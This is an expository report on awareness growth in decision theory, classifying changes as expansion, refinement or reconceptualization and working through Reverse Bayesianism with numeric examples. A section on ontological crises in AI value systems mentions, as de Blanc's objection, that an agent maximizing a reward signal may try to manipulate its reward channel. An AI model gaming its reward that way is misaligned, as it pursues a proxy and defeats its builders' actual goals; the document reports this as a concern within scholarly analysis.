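# Expansion, refinement and reconceptualization: three kinds of awareness change

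## What an awareness change is, and why its kind matters

In decision theory and formal epistemology, an agent's awareness is the set of propositions the agent can entertain at a given time, whether or not the agent believes them. An awareness change is a change in that set. In ordinary learning, by contrast, the agent finds out that a possibility it was already aware of is true, or likelier than it seemed. The idea of a global greenhouse effect lay outside the science of early industrialists, so they could not assign it even a low probability when they made plans.

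In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson use the industrialists as a dramatic example alongside more ordinary ones, such as a person who compares careers and forgets to think about health. They call someone aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Absent-mindedness therefore counts as limited awareness, just as missing concepts do.

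How much of an agent's earlier thinking survives an awareness change depends on how the old possibilities relate to the new ones. The agent may add new possibilities, divide an old one into several, or find that the old descriptions no longer fit the world exactly. Economists and philosophers have worked mostly on the first two kinds of change. The third worries people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because an AI system's goal may be defined in terms of the old descriptions.

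### States, credences and one bet

In an example from de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), someone has received a wrapped book. She thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems, and she has never heard of short stories.

Her model has two states, "novel" and "poems". A state is a complete way things could be, described as finely as the model allows, and the state space is the set of all states. The event algebra consists of the propositions she can build from the states with "and", "or" and "not". The four propositions here are "novel", "poems", "novel or poems" (always true in this model) and "novel and poems" (always false). Her credences are degrees of belief from 0 to 1 that obey the rules of probability, so "novel or poems" gets 1. She gives 0.6 to "novel" and 0.4 to "poems".

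Now a friend offers her a bet on the book's contents. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, judged by the agent's goal. Accepting the bet has a utility of 10 if the book is a novel and −10 if it is poems, and refusing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of accepting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is higher than that of refusing, so she accepts.

The standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalization. After learning E, the agent's new credence in any proposition A is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate it with a conservationist who may release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She thinks the moth has a 0.6 chance of success in a drought and 0.9 without one, and her credence in a drought is 0.5, so her overall credence in success is 0.75. If she learns that there is a drought, her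 credence in success falls to 0.6. Her algebra already contained all the propositions involved.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish whether an agent planned for a piece of learning from whether its content was familiar. The conservationist should conditionalize on the drought news even if it catches her off guard, because its content is familiar. But when she sees the moth settle on a native plant and realizes for the first time that it might become a pest itself, she has nothing to conditionalize on, because her model contained neither "pest" nor "no pest". Steele and Stefánsson also argue that an agent can foresee, in general terms, that something unfamiliar will come up. The test for an awareness change is therefore whether the old algebra could express the content, not whether the agent was surprised.

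### Why conditionalization cannot admit a new possibility

Suppose the owner of the parcel now hears of short stories. She previously had no credence in "stories", high or low, and must now assign one. But her credence in "novel or poems" is already 1, and "stories" is incompatible with both. If she keeps her old credences, she has to give "stories" credence 0.

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, sets out why she could then never recover. For any evidence E that she thinks possible,

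P(stories | E) = P(stories and E) / P(E).

"Stories and E" entails "stories", so her credence in it cannot exceed 0, and the fraction is 0. Even a title page reading "Collected Stories" would not raise her credence in "stories". Romanovskiy's scientific example is general relativity. A physicist following these rules would have to give it credence 0 when it was published and ever after, whatever astronomers observed.

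One repair is to reserve some credence from the start for a catch-all proposition, "something other than what I have described". Many philosophers distrust the catch-all because nobody has a principled way to set the size of the reserve, though de Canson defends it. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to let the set of possibilities depend on the agent's awareness. On their approach, the agent gave credence 1 to "one of the possibilities I recognize", which covered novels and poems yesterday and now also covers stories. This removes the contradiction, but the agent still needs a rule other than conditionalization to set the new credences.

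### Three kinds of change

Hearing of short stories is an *expansion* because the agent adds a state incompatible with all the old ones. If she instead learns that poems can be in verse or in prose, the change is a *refinement*. "Poems" splits into two finer states, and the old proposition remains as their union, "verse poems or prose poems". Noticing that the book may be a hardback or a paperback is also a refinement, since it splits both old states.

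Economists draw the same line in terms of sets. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, allowed for both kinds, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) restates the difference: refinement leaves the state space Ω as it was and puts a richer algebra on it, while expansion replaces Ω with a larger space, Ω ∪ Ω′. (The points of Ω may be finer than anything the agent can yet distinguish, which is how the space can stay fixed while her own states divide.)

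A *reconceptualization* is a change after which some old propositions have no exact counterpart in the new model. Suppose a small child believes that the ground is flat and that "down" is the same direction everywhere, and then somebody shows the child a globe. "The cup fell down" still works well enough, because down is still one direction within a room. But "Australia is below us" has no exact counterpart. It could become "Australia is nearer the centre of the Earth", which is false, or "Australia lies beyond the floor", which is true in London and false in Sydney. Each version keeps only part of what the child meant.

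This report uses "reconceptualization" for convenience. It is not an established term in the unawareness literature, which mostly doesn't cover such cases. Steele and Stefánsson note that an awareness change may involve deleting possibilities as well as adding or splitting them, but they set deletion aside. Their one example of rational deletion is a former believer in homeopathy who finds that it has no physical effect and drops it from the list of alternative physical treatments.

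### What each kind leaves standing

The bet on the parcel shows why the classification matters. After the refinement, the agent can leave 0.6 on "novel" and divide the 0.4 on "poems" between verse and prose in any proportion. Each new state lies inside exactly one old state and can be given that state's utility, so verse and prose both count as −10. The expected utility of the bet is 2 however she divides the 0.4. Her old beliefs and goal therefore give her a complete starting point that she can act on at once, though she may discover that she cares about the difference between verse and prose, or that thinking about it changes her mind about novels.

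Expansion adds a state for which her old attitudes supply neither a credence nor a utility. Suppose she gives "stories" a credence of 0.2 and shrinks the others in proportion, as required by Reverse Bayesianism (the rule that the ratios between old credences stay the same when awareness grows). "Novel" falls to 0.48 and "poems" to 0.32. The bet covered only novels and poems, so its terms don't settle the utility of the new state. If stories count as a loss, accepting is worth 4.8 − 5.2 = −0.4 and she should refuse. If stories void the bet, accepting is worth 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6 and she should accept. Her old utilities are all unchanged, but her decision depends on one that her old goal never assigned.

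Switching to the globe also creates a problem for the part of the goal the child already had. Suppose the child most wants to stand at the bottom of the world. On the flat model, a definite set of states would fulfil that wish. On the new model, the child could settle for the South Pole, the point on the far side of the Earth, or its centre, but none of these is *the* bottom of the world. Wishes about cups and floors carry over, but for wishes like this one the child has to choose a translation, and neither model alone determines which to choose.

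### Ontological crises

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, raised this difficulty for artificial agents. An ontology, in this usage, is the stock of states and objects in an agent's world model. The programmers write a goal as a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of an initial ontology, O₀:

U: O₀ → ℝ.

Later the agent comes to believe that a different ontology, O₁, models its environment more accurately. It now predicts the results of its actions in terms of O₁, but U is defined only over states of O₀, so the agent cannot rank the outcomes it predicts. An agent is in an ontological crisis when, as here, its goal refers to an ontology it has given up.

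De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has been taught classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. De Blanc proposes to map the new states back to the old ones and use that map to assign each new state a utility. He calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point.

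One can also avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc objects, with good reason, that the builders care about what happens in the environment, and that the reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate.

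An ontological crisis, as defined, can come from different kinds of awareness change. U has no value for a quantum state, and it has none for a state that an expansion adds, though after an expansion it still works for all the other states. A crisis can also occur without an awareness change. The encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much early alignment discussion took place, gives a believer's loss of faith as its human example. Goals that came from a religious view of life may well stop making sense afterwards. But the former believer can usually still entertain the proposition that God exists and now gives it a low credence, so the change is one of belief. Diagnosing a crisis therefore requires looking at the agent's models before and after the change, not only at its distress.

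### Two literatures and the gap between them

Philosophers of science encountered the problem early, when they considered scientific theories that nobody had yet thought of. In 1970 Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all and proposed that investigators calculate probabilities only within the limited set of hypotheses in each investigation. In 1980 Clark Glymour raised the related problem of old evidence. If scientists are already certain of a fact when a new theory explains it, conditionalizing on that fact cannot raise their credence in the theory. John Earman discussed the problem of new theories at length in his 1992 book.

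A separate line of research began in computer science and economics. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern modelled awareness formally in 1987. In the 1990s the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini studied agents who do not know a fact and do not know that they do not know it. Much of the later work concerned games in which players differ in what they are aware of. Karni and Vierø instead studied a single decision-maker whose universe expands, and asked how her beliefs should evolve.

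Work on ontological crises developed separately from this. De Blanc's paper cites only Hutter's introduction to AIXI. Later writers on alignment took up the problem, often calling it ontology identification, and focused on goals throughout.

The two sides hold different things fixed, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's ends as given and ask about her credences. Karni and Vierø link preferences before and after the change with an axiom that the ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts are under consideration, so tastes stay fixed while beliefs change. De Blanc supposes that the agent already believes the new model and asks what happens to the goal. An agent that undergoes such a change faces both questions at once.

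*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to joining them. It cites the research on Reverse Bayesianism and builds a learning agent that can reach states outside its model. The agent first gives a new state the average estimated value of the states it knows, then corrects the estimate as rewards come in. This is expansion only, since known states never leave the model. The reward function also covers every state from the outset, including undiscovered ones, so the goal is never in doubt. De Blanc's complaint about reward channels applies here too.

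The economics paper *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who suspects that she may one day observe something that makes her abandon her current world view, though she cannot predict what. She summarizes this prospect in a single number, v\*, her best guess at the discounted expected value of such a paradigm shift. The number is useful for deciding whether to explore, but it assumes that she will have some way of valuing outcomes after the shift, which an ontological crisis puts in question.

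Explicit links to AI are rare, and the clearest is a July 2023 post, *Open-minded updatelessness*. In it, Macé, Clifton and Kollin draw on Karni and Vierø and on Steele and Stefánsson to ask what an advanced AI system should do when it has committed itself to a plan and then thinks of something that would have changed the plan. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is that both dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly, so she plans to dare whatever happens, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. The opponent dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might dare regardless of her policy. If p is the prior credence she now thinks she should have given to that type of opponent, sticking to her plan has an expected utility of −10p, while a policy of swerving when the opponent dares has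 an expected utility of −1. She should therefore change course if p is above 1/10.

This is an expansion, and it doesn't change Alice's payoffs for each outcome. Macé and colleagues leave for future work whether agents should be equally open-minded about their values, and point to discussions of ontological crises in a footnote.

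## Comparing the two models step by step

Classifying an awareness change means comparing the old model's states with the new model's, before asking how the agent's credences should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues for this order. He divides awareness growth into two stages: revising what the agent is aware of, and extending her beliefs accordingly. On his view, we need a theory of the first stage before we can properly define a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism.

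The comparison takes four steps:

1. List the states of the old model and the states of the new one.
2. For each new state, ask whether it fixes exactly one old state.
3. For each old state, ask whether it has a successor, meaning a new state that fixes it.
4. Ask whether the old propositions, carried over in this way, keep their truth conditions, their predictions and their behaviour under actions.

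Steps 2 and 3 yield a map, f, from new states to old ones, because a finer description determines a coarser one. Someone who knows that a book is a paperback novel knows that it is a novel, but not the other way round. An old proposition A becomes the set of new states that f maps into A, written f⁻¹(A), and a new state s can be given the utility of the old state f(s).

Maps of this sort have a precedent in economics. Steele and Stefánsson point to models of games by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in which a projection maps each state of a richer state space to exactly one state of a poorer one.

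### The cinema example

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone wondering whether to see tonight's international film at her local cinema. She cannot find out which film it is without going there. She thinks it will be in French or German, and will be a thriller or a comedy.

For step 1, Steele and Stefánsson build states from basic propositions, which are simple statements without "and", "or" or "not". This agent's basic propositions are "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy". A candidate state marks each one true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. She takes a film to have exactly one language and one genre, which leaves four states.

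The story then continues in two ways. In one, she remembers that her French and German are poor and realizes that her enjoyment will depend on whether the level of the language is high or low. In the other, she realizes that the film might be a drama. Each row of the table lists an old state and its successors.

| Old state | After she thinks of language level | After she thinks of dramas |
|---|---|---|
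| French thriller | French thriller, high; French thriller, low | French thriller |
| French comedy | French comedy, high; French comedy, low | French comedy |
| German thriller | German thriller, high; German thriller, low | German thriller |
| German comedy | German comedy, high; German comedy, low | German comedy |
| none | none | French drama; German drama |

When she thinks of language level, four states become eight. Each of the eight fixes one old state, and each old state has two successors. The map is total, because it gives every new state an old one, and onto, because it reaches every old state. A total, onto map that passes step 4 marks a refinement. "Thriller" survives as the union of four finer states. (If the map were also one-to-one, she would only have renamed her states, and her awareness would not have changed.)

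When she thinks of dramas, the four states become six. Four of these are the old states, but a French drama is neither a French thriller nor a French comedy, so it corresponds to no old state. The map from new states to old ones is now defined on only part of the new space, and it is one-to-one and onto there, which identifies the change as an expansion.

Expansion complicates negations. In the old model, "not a thriller" and "comedy" were true in the same states, so they were one proposition in the algebra. In the new model they differ, because a drama is neither a thriller nor a comedy. The map carries the old proposition over to "comedy". For an expansion, then, step 4 can require only that old propositions keep their truth conditions within the old states, and one has to decide separately what they mean in the new ones.

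We need the map because the number of states alone doesn't determine the kind of change. Steele and Stefánsson mention a variant in which German has no levels of difficulty, so only the French states split. This also takes her from four states to six, as the dramas did, but here the map is total and the change is a refinement.

### Do the states become longer?

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement from expansion by the length of states, which is the number of basic propositions true in each state. "French thriller" has length 2, and "French thriller, high" has length 3. When the number of states grows, they call the change a pure refinement if at least some states become longer and a pure expansion if none do.

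This works for all the versions of the example so far. But suppose she thinks of language level and dramas at once. She now has two languages, three genres and two levels, which makes 12 states, each of length 3. There are more states and they are longer, so taken literally, the definition makes this a pure refinement. Yet four of the 12 states are dramas, which fix no old state. Steele and Stefánsson can't have intended this, since they use the same case as an example of a mixed change.

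In their book, Steele and Stefánsson add a condition that the old and new lists have no states in common after a pure refinement. This doesn't help with the 12 films, since none of them was on the old list. It also excludes one of the book's own examples. A tenant is choosing whether to keep renting or buy, and the landlord may raise the rent, sell the flat, or either leave the rent alone or lower it. Counting the last two as one possibility gives six states. She then hears that interest rates may rise, which is assumed to matter only if she buys. The three "buy" states each split in two and the three "rent" states stay the same, which makes nine. The book presents this as a refinement, although three states appear on both lists.

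The map classifies both cases as Steele and Stefánsson intend. Each of the nine housing states determines one of the six old ones, so the tenant's change is a refinement. Only eight of the 12 films determine an old state, with two films for each state determined, so the cinema-goer's change is mixed.

### Mixed changes, deletions and coarsenings

A mixed change combines refinement and expansion, so some old states have several successors and some new states correspond to no old state. It can usually be broken into stages. The cinema-goer could have gone from four states to six by adding dramas and then to 12 by splitting every state, or from four to eight by splitting and then to 12 by adding dramas. Although the result is the same, it helps to separate the two parts because the map gives her a utility for the eight thriller and comedy states but not for the four drama states.

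Deletion appears at step 3, as an old state without a successor. Steele and Stefánsson's formal model cannot represent deletion, because awareness in it grows from a set X of basic propositions to X⁺, which contains all of X and something more. They set such losses aside because including them would complicate the model and because theories of rational belief change traditionally deal with gaining information, not with forgetting.

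Giving a state credence 0 is different from deleting it. If the cinema-goer reads that the cinema has stopped showing comedies, she gives the two comedy states credence 0, but they stay in her model and she can still say what would have been true in them. Deleting them would remove them from the algebra. Deletion doesn't change how the map treats the surviving states, each of which still inherits a utility from the old state that it fixes.

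Coarsening is refinement in reverse. The agent merges several old states into one, so the new state fails step 2 by being compatible with more than one old state. Chang and Fung (2013), in *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks*, treat this as a routine operation. A Bayesian network is a model that represents the probabilistic dependencies between variables as a graph, and merging similar or improbable states saves computation. (Their abstract uses "expansion" for drawing finer distinctions, which is refinement in the sense used here. The literature's labels don't travel well, and it's safer to look at the map.)

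One can detect a coarsening by running the comparison backwards, from old states to new ones. If each old state determines exactly one new state, the old model could already express everything in the new one, and the agent has only lost detail. After she stops distinguishing genres, "thriller" has no exact counterpart, so the definition of reconceptualization, read literally, would cover this case too. It makes sense to reserve that label for changes with no acceptable map in either direction.

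Coarsening can also follow from a discovery. In a footnote, de Canson imagines a reader who thinks that a book might be by bell hooks or by Gloria Jean Watkins, not knowing that these are two names for one person. When the reader finds out, the model goes from two states to one. One could call this a merger, or one could say that a new state replaced both old ones, which were deleted because each had the book written by one woman and not by the other. Either way, no state in the new model corresponds to the reader's old credence that hooks rather than Watkins wrote the book.

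### Why an onto map is not enough

The existence of a map that passes steps 2 and 3 does not show that the new model refines the old one. Whenever the old list of states isn't empty and the new list is at least as long, the new states can be mapped to the old ones so that every old state is reached. For example, the eight planets can be mapped onto the four films in the cinema programme, two planets to each film, even though the planets are not a refinement of the films.

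The same holds for lists that do concern the same subject. There are 40,824 onto maps from the cinema-goer's eight states to her original four, and only one leaves language and genre in place. Another swaps the languages, sending every French state to a German one. Logic alone can't rule out the wrong maps, because all 40,824 preserve the logical relations between the old propositions. Under any total map, the set of new states that corresponds to "A and B" is the overlap of the sets for A and for B, and "or" and "not" are preserved too. Picking the right map also requires knowing what the states represent.

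The most direct check is whether the map preserves truth conditions. An old proposition passes if the map assigns it exactly those new states in which it is true, as the agent used it. The map that swaps languages fails because it assigns "the film is German" to the states where the film is French.

How strict this check should be is open to dispute. Steele and Stefánsson consider nineteenth-century physicists who had wondered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but had never thought of special relativity. Steele and Stefánsson find it more natural to treat the hypothesis of a constant measured speed as the same proposition before and after Einstein connected it to a new theory, although the physicists understand it differently. They even allow one proposition to correspond to different sets of states at different stages of awareness. Someone could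 argue instead that the hypothesis became a different proposition once Einstein had made the connection.

Their attitude is right for classification. If every new connection created a new proposition, every awareness change would be a reconceptualization and the classification would be useless. The classification should depend on whether each new state settles the old issue. A state described with special relativity settles what the instruments would show.

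Predictions provide another, weaker check. If the old model gives probabilities, the new one only has to agree with them on average. Suppose the cinema-goer used to think she had a 0.7 chance of enjoying a French thriller. She now puts it at 0.4 if the language is hard and 0.9 if it is easy. With weights of 0.4 for hard and 0.6 for easy, the average is still 0.7 (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9). If her new figures were 0.4 and 0.5, no weighting would give 0.7, so she would have changed her mind about French thrillers as well as splitting them. But she would still know which films were French thrillers, so the change would be a refinement combined with a change of belief.

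Behaviour under actions can be checked in a similar way. Write T(s, a) for the state that follows in the old model when the agent takes action a in state s, and T⁺(s, a) for the same thing in the new model. The map respects the action if

f(T⁺(s, a)) = T(f(s), a).

Acting and then translating leads to the same state in the old model as translating and then acting. De Blanc uses this kind of comparison to build approximate translations, and illustrates it with a corridor. Checks on predictions and actions matter most when nobody can ask the agent what it meant, as with a machine-learned model whose states have no names.

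When the child exchanges a flat Earth for a globe, every candidate map from the old model to the new one fails. In the flat model, each object has a height, measured along a single direction, and a cup gets lower when it is dropped. One candidate map translates height into distance from the centre of the Earth. This works for dropped cups, which get lower everywhere on the globe, but it fails for long beams. In the flat model, a straight, level beam has the same height along its whole length, whereas on the globe a very long straight beam that is level in the middle is further from the Earth's centre at its ends.

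Another candidate measures height along the vertical line through London. This map handles straight beams correctly and places Australia below us, but a cup dropped in Sydney gains height. Defending the map by saying that the child was merely mistaken about cups in Australia would mean that "down" is no longer the way things fall, which was a large part of what the child meant by it. When no map passes step 4, the change is a reconceptualization.

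| Result of the comparison | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every new state fixes one old state, and every old state has a successor | Refinement | Language level: 4 states become 8 |
| Some new states fix no old state, and the rest match the old states one to one | Expansion | Dramas: 4 states become 6 |
| Some new states fix no old state, and some old states have several successors | Mixed change | Level and dramas together: 4 states become 12 |
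| Some old states have no successor | Deletion, possibly alongside other changes | Homeopathy leaves the list of physical treatments |
| Every old state fixes one new state, and some new states cover several old ones | Coarsening | Genre dropped: 4 states become 2 |
| No map passes step 4 in either direction | Reconceptualization | Flat Earth to globe |

### How other definitions compare

*Unforeseen Evidence* works with events instead of states. An agent becomes more aware when her new algebra Σ₁, on the same state space Ω, contains every event of her old algebra Σ₀. In the paper's leading example, a patient thinks that he has disease A, B or C, and his doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2. Ω has four points, but the patient's old algebra had only eight events because it didn't separate C1 from C2. His new algebra has 16.

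For finite models, this agrees with the map test. One sends each of the smallest events in the new algebra to the smallest old event that contains it, so C1 and C2 both go to C. The paper also gives a formula for an expansion that involves no refinement. The space grows to Ω ∪ Ω′, and

Σ₀ = {E ∩ Ω : E ∈ Σ₁}.

This means that restricting the new events to the old states gives back exactly the old events. The cinema-goer satisfies this condition when she adds only dramas, but not when she also thinks of language level, because "high" then marks a new distinction among the old states.

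This framework doesn't need step 4. Old and new events are subsets of the same Ω, so an old event keeps its truth conditions by stipulation. Someone who has only two separate models lacks this guarantee and must first establish that a shared space exists.

*Unforeseen Evidence* uses "paradigm shift" in a way that could mislead here. Suppose the agent discovers a new dimension, such as language level, so that each state is now a pair of an old state and a value on that dimension. The event "the level is high" contains part of every old state but all of none. Learning such an event can change the agent's credences in almost any way, which is why the paper likens it to a paradigm shift. But every old event remains in the new algebra, and the map just drops the new dimension. By the test above, this is an ordinary refinement followed by a large change in belief.

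De Canson uses the wrapped book to sort cases by how the new propositions relate logically to the old ones. Growth is *orthogonal* when the new propositions are logically independent of the old, as with hardback and paperback. It is *internal* when they divide a single old proposition, as verse and prose divide poems, and *lateral* when the new proposition is incompatible with the old ones, as with short stories. The two original states become four in orthogonal growth and three in the other two kinds, so here too the number of states alone would not distinguish internal from lateral growth.

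On the map test, orthogonal and internal growth are both refinements, but orthogonal growth splits every old state while internal growth splits only one. Many cases lie in between, such as the tenant's interest rates, which split three of six states. Lateral growth is expansion. De Canson calls her three types pre-theoretical. She argues that the distinction between internal and lateral growth ultimately disappears, because a rational agent's old model would already contain a catch-all that includes "short stories".

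## When possibilities are added

After an expansion, the agent has new states on which her old credences give no guidance. The best-known rule for this situation is Reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø derive from assumptions about how an agent chooses between bets.

### States built from acts and consequences

Most decision theories take the list of states as given. Karni and Vierø construct the states from the acts an agent thinks she can perform and the consequences she thinks they can have. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so anyone who knew the state would know what each act would lead to. With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ states.

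Suppose a commuter can take the bus or the train and thinks each may arrive on time or late. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states: both are on time, only the bus is, only the train is, or neither is.

She then hears that the train divides halfway, and that passengers in the rear carriages end up in the wrong town. Ending up in the wrong town is a third consequence, so there are now 3² = 9 states. Four of them are the old ones. In the other five, at least one act leads to the wrong town, so none of them falls under an old state, and the change is an expansion. Karni and Vierø's historical example is Columbus, who could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

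If she had instead discovered that she could hire a bicycle, she would have three acts and two consequences, which give 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, depending on whether she would be on time or late by bicycle, so this is a refinement. Karni and Vierø compare it to the invention of option trading, which gave investors a new way to make familiar kinds of gains and losses.

They also distinguish conceivable states from feasible ones, meaning those to which the agent gives positive credence. All nine states are conceivable for the commuter who has heard about the dividing train. But if she is sure that the bus never goes to the wrong town, only six are feasible.

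An agent can also discover that an act she knows about may have a known consequence that she had thought it couldn't have. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Karni and Vierø call this the discovery of a new link between an act and a consequence. It makes a conceivable state feasible without adding any states, so in the terms used here it is a change of belief, not of awareness. Conditionalization still can't produce this change, because the agent's credence in the state was 0.

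### Deriving the rule

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they use axioms to connect her two sets of preferences. Their axiom about lotteries, mentioned earlier, ensures that old consequences keep their utilities. A further axiom, awareness consistency, requires that if two bets pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent ranks them as she did when she knew only the old states.

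The commuter example shows why this fixes the ratios. Suppose her credence is 0.45 that both services will be on time and 0.15 that only the bus will be. She is then indifferent between a bet that pays 1 unit of utility in the first case and a bet that pays 3 units in the second, since 0.45 × 1 = 0.15 × 3. Now she learns about the dividing train, and both bets pay nothing in the new states. By awareness consistency she is still indifferent, so her new credences in the two original cases must also be in the ratio 3 to 1.

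The same argument works for any two incompatible propositions A and B that consist of old states and have positive credence. Choose payoffs x and y so that xP(A) = yP(B). The agent is indifferent before the discovery and must be indifferent after it, so

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = y / x = P(A) / P(B),

where P⁺ stands for her new credences.

It is called reverse Bayesianism because if the commuter conditionalized her new credences on the old states, she would get her old credences back. For refinements, Karni and Vierø use a corresponding axiom. The old states, now split, still cover every possibility, so each keeps its exact credence as well as its ratio to the others. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013), a follow-up, replaced expected utility with weaker axioms, which require only that the agent's choices reflect a single set of probabilities.

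### How much credence the new states receive

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine δ, the total credence of the new states. The commuter's old states must share the remaining 1 − δ in their old proportions, but δ can be any number that is at least 0 and less than 1. The table shows two possibilities.

| State | Before | After, if δ = 0.04 | After, if δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.45 | 0.432 | 0.36 |
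| Only the bus on time | 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.12 |
| Only the train on time | 0.30 | 0.288 | 0.24 |
| Both late | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.08 |
| Train goes to the wrong town | none | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Her decision depends on which column she adopts. Suppose arriving on time has a utility of 20, arriving late 0, and ending up in the wrong town −15. Before the discovery, the bus was worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the train 0.75 × 20 = 15. Afterwards the train is worth 15(1 − δ) − 15δ = 15 − 30δ. If the bus is still worth 12, she should take the train when δ is below 0.1 and the bus when it is above.

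Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it doesn't tell an agent what credences to start with. This is fair, but the gap matters more here because an agent whose awareness keeps growing must make a new judgement each time it grows, while a Bayesian who never meets a new possibility chooses her starting credences only once.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2021) closes part of the gap by also assuming act independence, which means that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what any other act would lead to. Suppose the commuter has learned that the train has a 0.2 chance of taking her to the wrong town. Her credence that the bus is on time is 0.6, so she gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to "bus on time, train to the wrong town" and 0.08 to "bus late, train to the wrong town". This also keeps the bus at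 12. The assumption determines how δ is divided among the new states, but she still needs another source for the value of δ.

Act independence suits acts whose outcomes are unrelated, like those of separate slot machines. Chakravarty and colleagues think it probably holds for groundwater contamination from fracking and explosions from imported liquefied gas. It fails for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. It would also fail for the commuter if fog delayed both buses and trains. She would then also need to know how the train going to the wrong town correlates with the bus being on time.

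When discoveries come from repeated sampling, some rules also supply δ. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) connects Reverse Bayesianism with statistical work on the discovery of new species. The oldest explicit rule for novelty, which Augustus De Morgan gave in 1838, assigns a credence of 1/(T + 1) to the next object being of a new kind after T draws. Each known kind gets a credence of n/(T + 1), where n is the number of times it has come up.

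Suppose someone has drawn six red balls and three blue ones. By De Morgan's rule, the next ball is red with probability 6/10, blue with probability 3/10, and some new colour with probability 1/10. If it is green, the probabilities for the following draw are 6/11 for red, 3/11 for blue, 1/11 for green and 1/11 for yet another colour. Red is still twice as likely as blue, because drawing a green ball changes neither count. Schipper shows that some widely used generalizations of the rule also satisfy Reverse Bayesianism, but some rules that treat the draws symmetrically do not.

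An agent who uses such a rule already expects that something unfamiliar may turn up, so she needs a form of catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2016) also extended their theory to agents who have beliefs about the chance of discovering unknown consequences. But neither approach determines how much credence a physicist should give a particular new theory when she first hears of it.

### When an old state becomes impossible

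The original theory assumes that a discovery never rules out a state the agent previously thought possible. Karni, Vierø and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey drop this assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (2020). In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has a 50–50 chance of being ready next month, and that otherwise he will be ready next year. He therefore assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of two states.

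The athlete then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, so he can't compete next month and may never compete again. Never competing again is a new consequence, and it adds a feasible state in which the drug ends his career while abstaining lets him return next year. The discovery also reduces to 0 his credence in the old state in which the drug gets him ready to compete next month.

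This change combines an expansion with a change of belief. It is not a deletion in the sense used earlier, because the athlete can still describe the state he has ruled out.

The generalized rule preserves ratios only between states that have positive credence both before and after the discovery. The three economists get this result by weakening awareness consistency to cover only pairs of bets that differ solely in these surviving states. But in their own example only one old state survives, the one in which the athlete returns next year whatever he does. A ratio requires two states, so the rule doesn't constrain his new credences.

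He could also reach his new credences in two steps, first giving the new state 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for each of the old ones, and then conditionalizing on the drug not having him ready next month. He ends up with 2/3 on the remaining old state and 1/3 on the new one. A single step could give the same numbers, but the difference matters if he has to make his decision after the first step and before the second. At that point he may still prefer the drug because it might get him back next month, whereas after the second step it has no advantage over abstaining.

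The three economists argue that the other ratios should stay fixed because evidence can only refute a hypothesis or support it. This doesn't justify the rule, because evidence often favours one hypothesis over another without refuting either, and a new possibility can do the same.

### Special relativity and the surprise party

Steele and Stefánsson build two counterexamples on this point. The first returns to the physicists who had never thought of special relativity. Once they learned of Einstein's theory and accepted it, they became more confident that the measured speed of light is constant, relative to the hypothesis that it depends on the observer's motion.

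In the second example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair, rather than being just warm friends or acquaintances. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never occurred to you. You reasonably become less confident of an affair relative to a warm friendship.

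The rule fails in the following invented example. Suppose you gave credence 0.8 to an affair, 0.15 to warm friendship and 0.05 to acquaintance. You now add the state "warm friends planning a party", give it 0.5, and scale down the old states in proportion. The affair falls to 0.4 and warm friendship without a party to 0.075. But "they are warm friends" is also true in the new state, so its total credence is 0.575. You used to consider an affair more than five times as likely as warm friendship, and you now consider it less likely.

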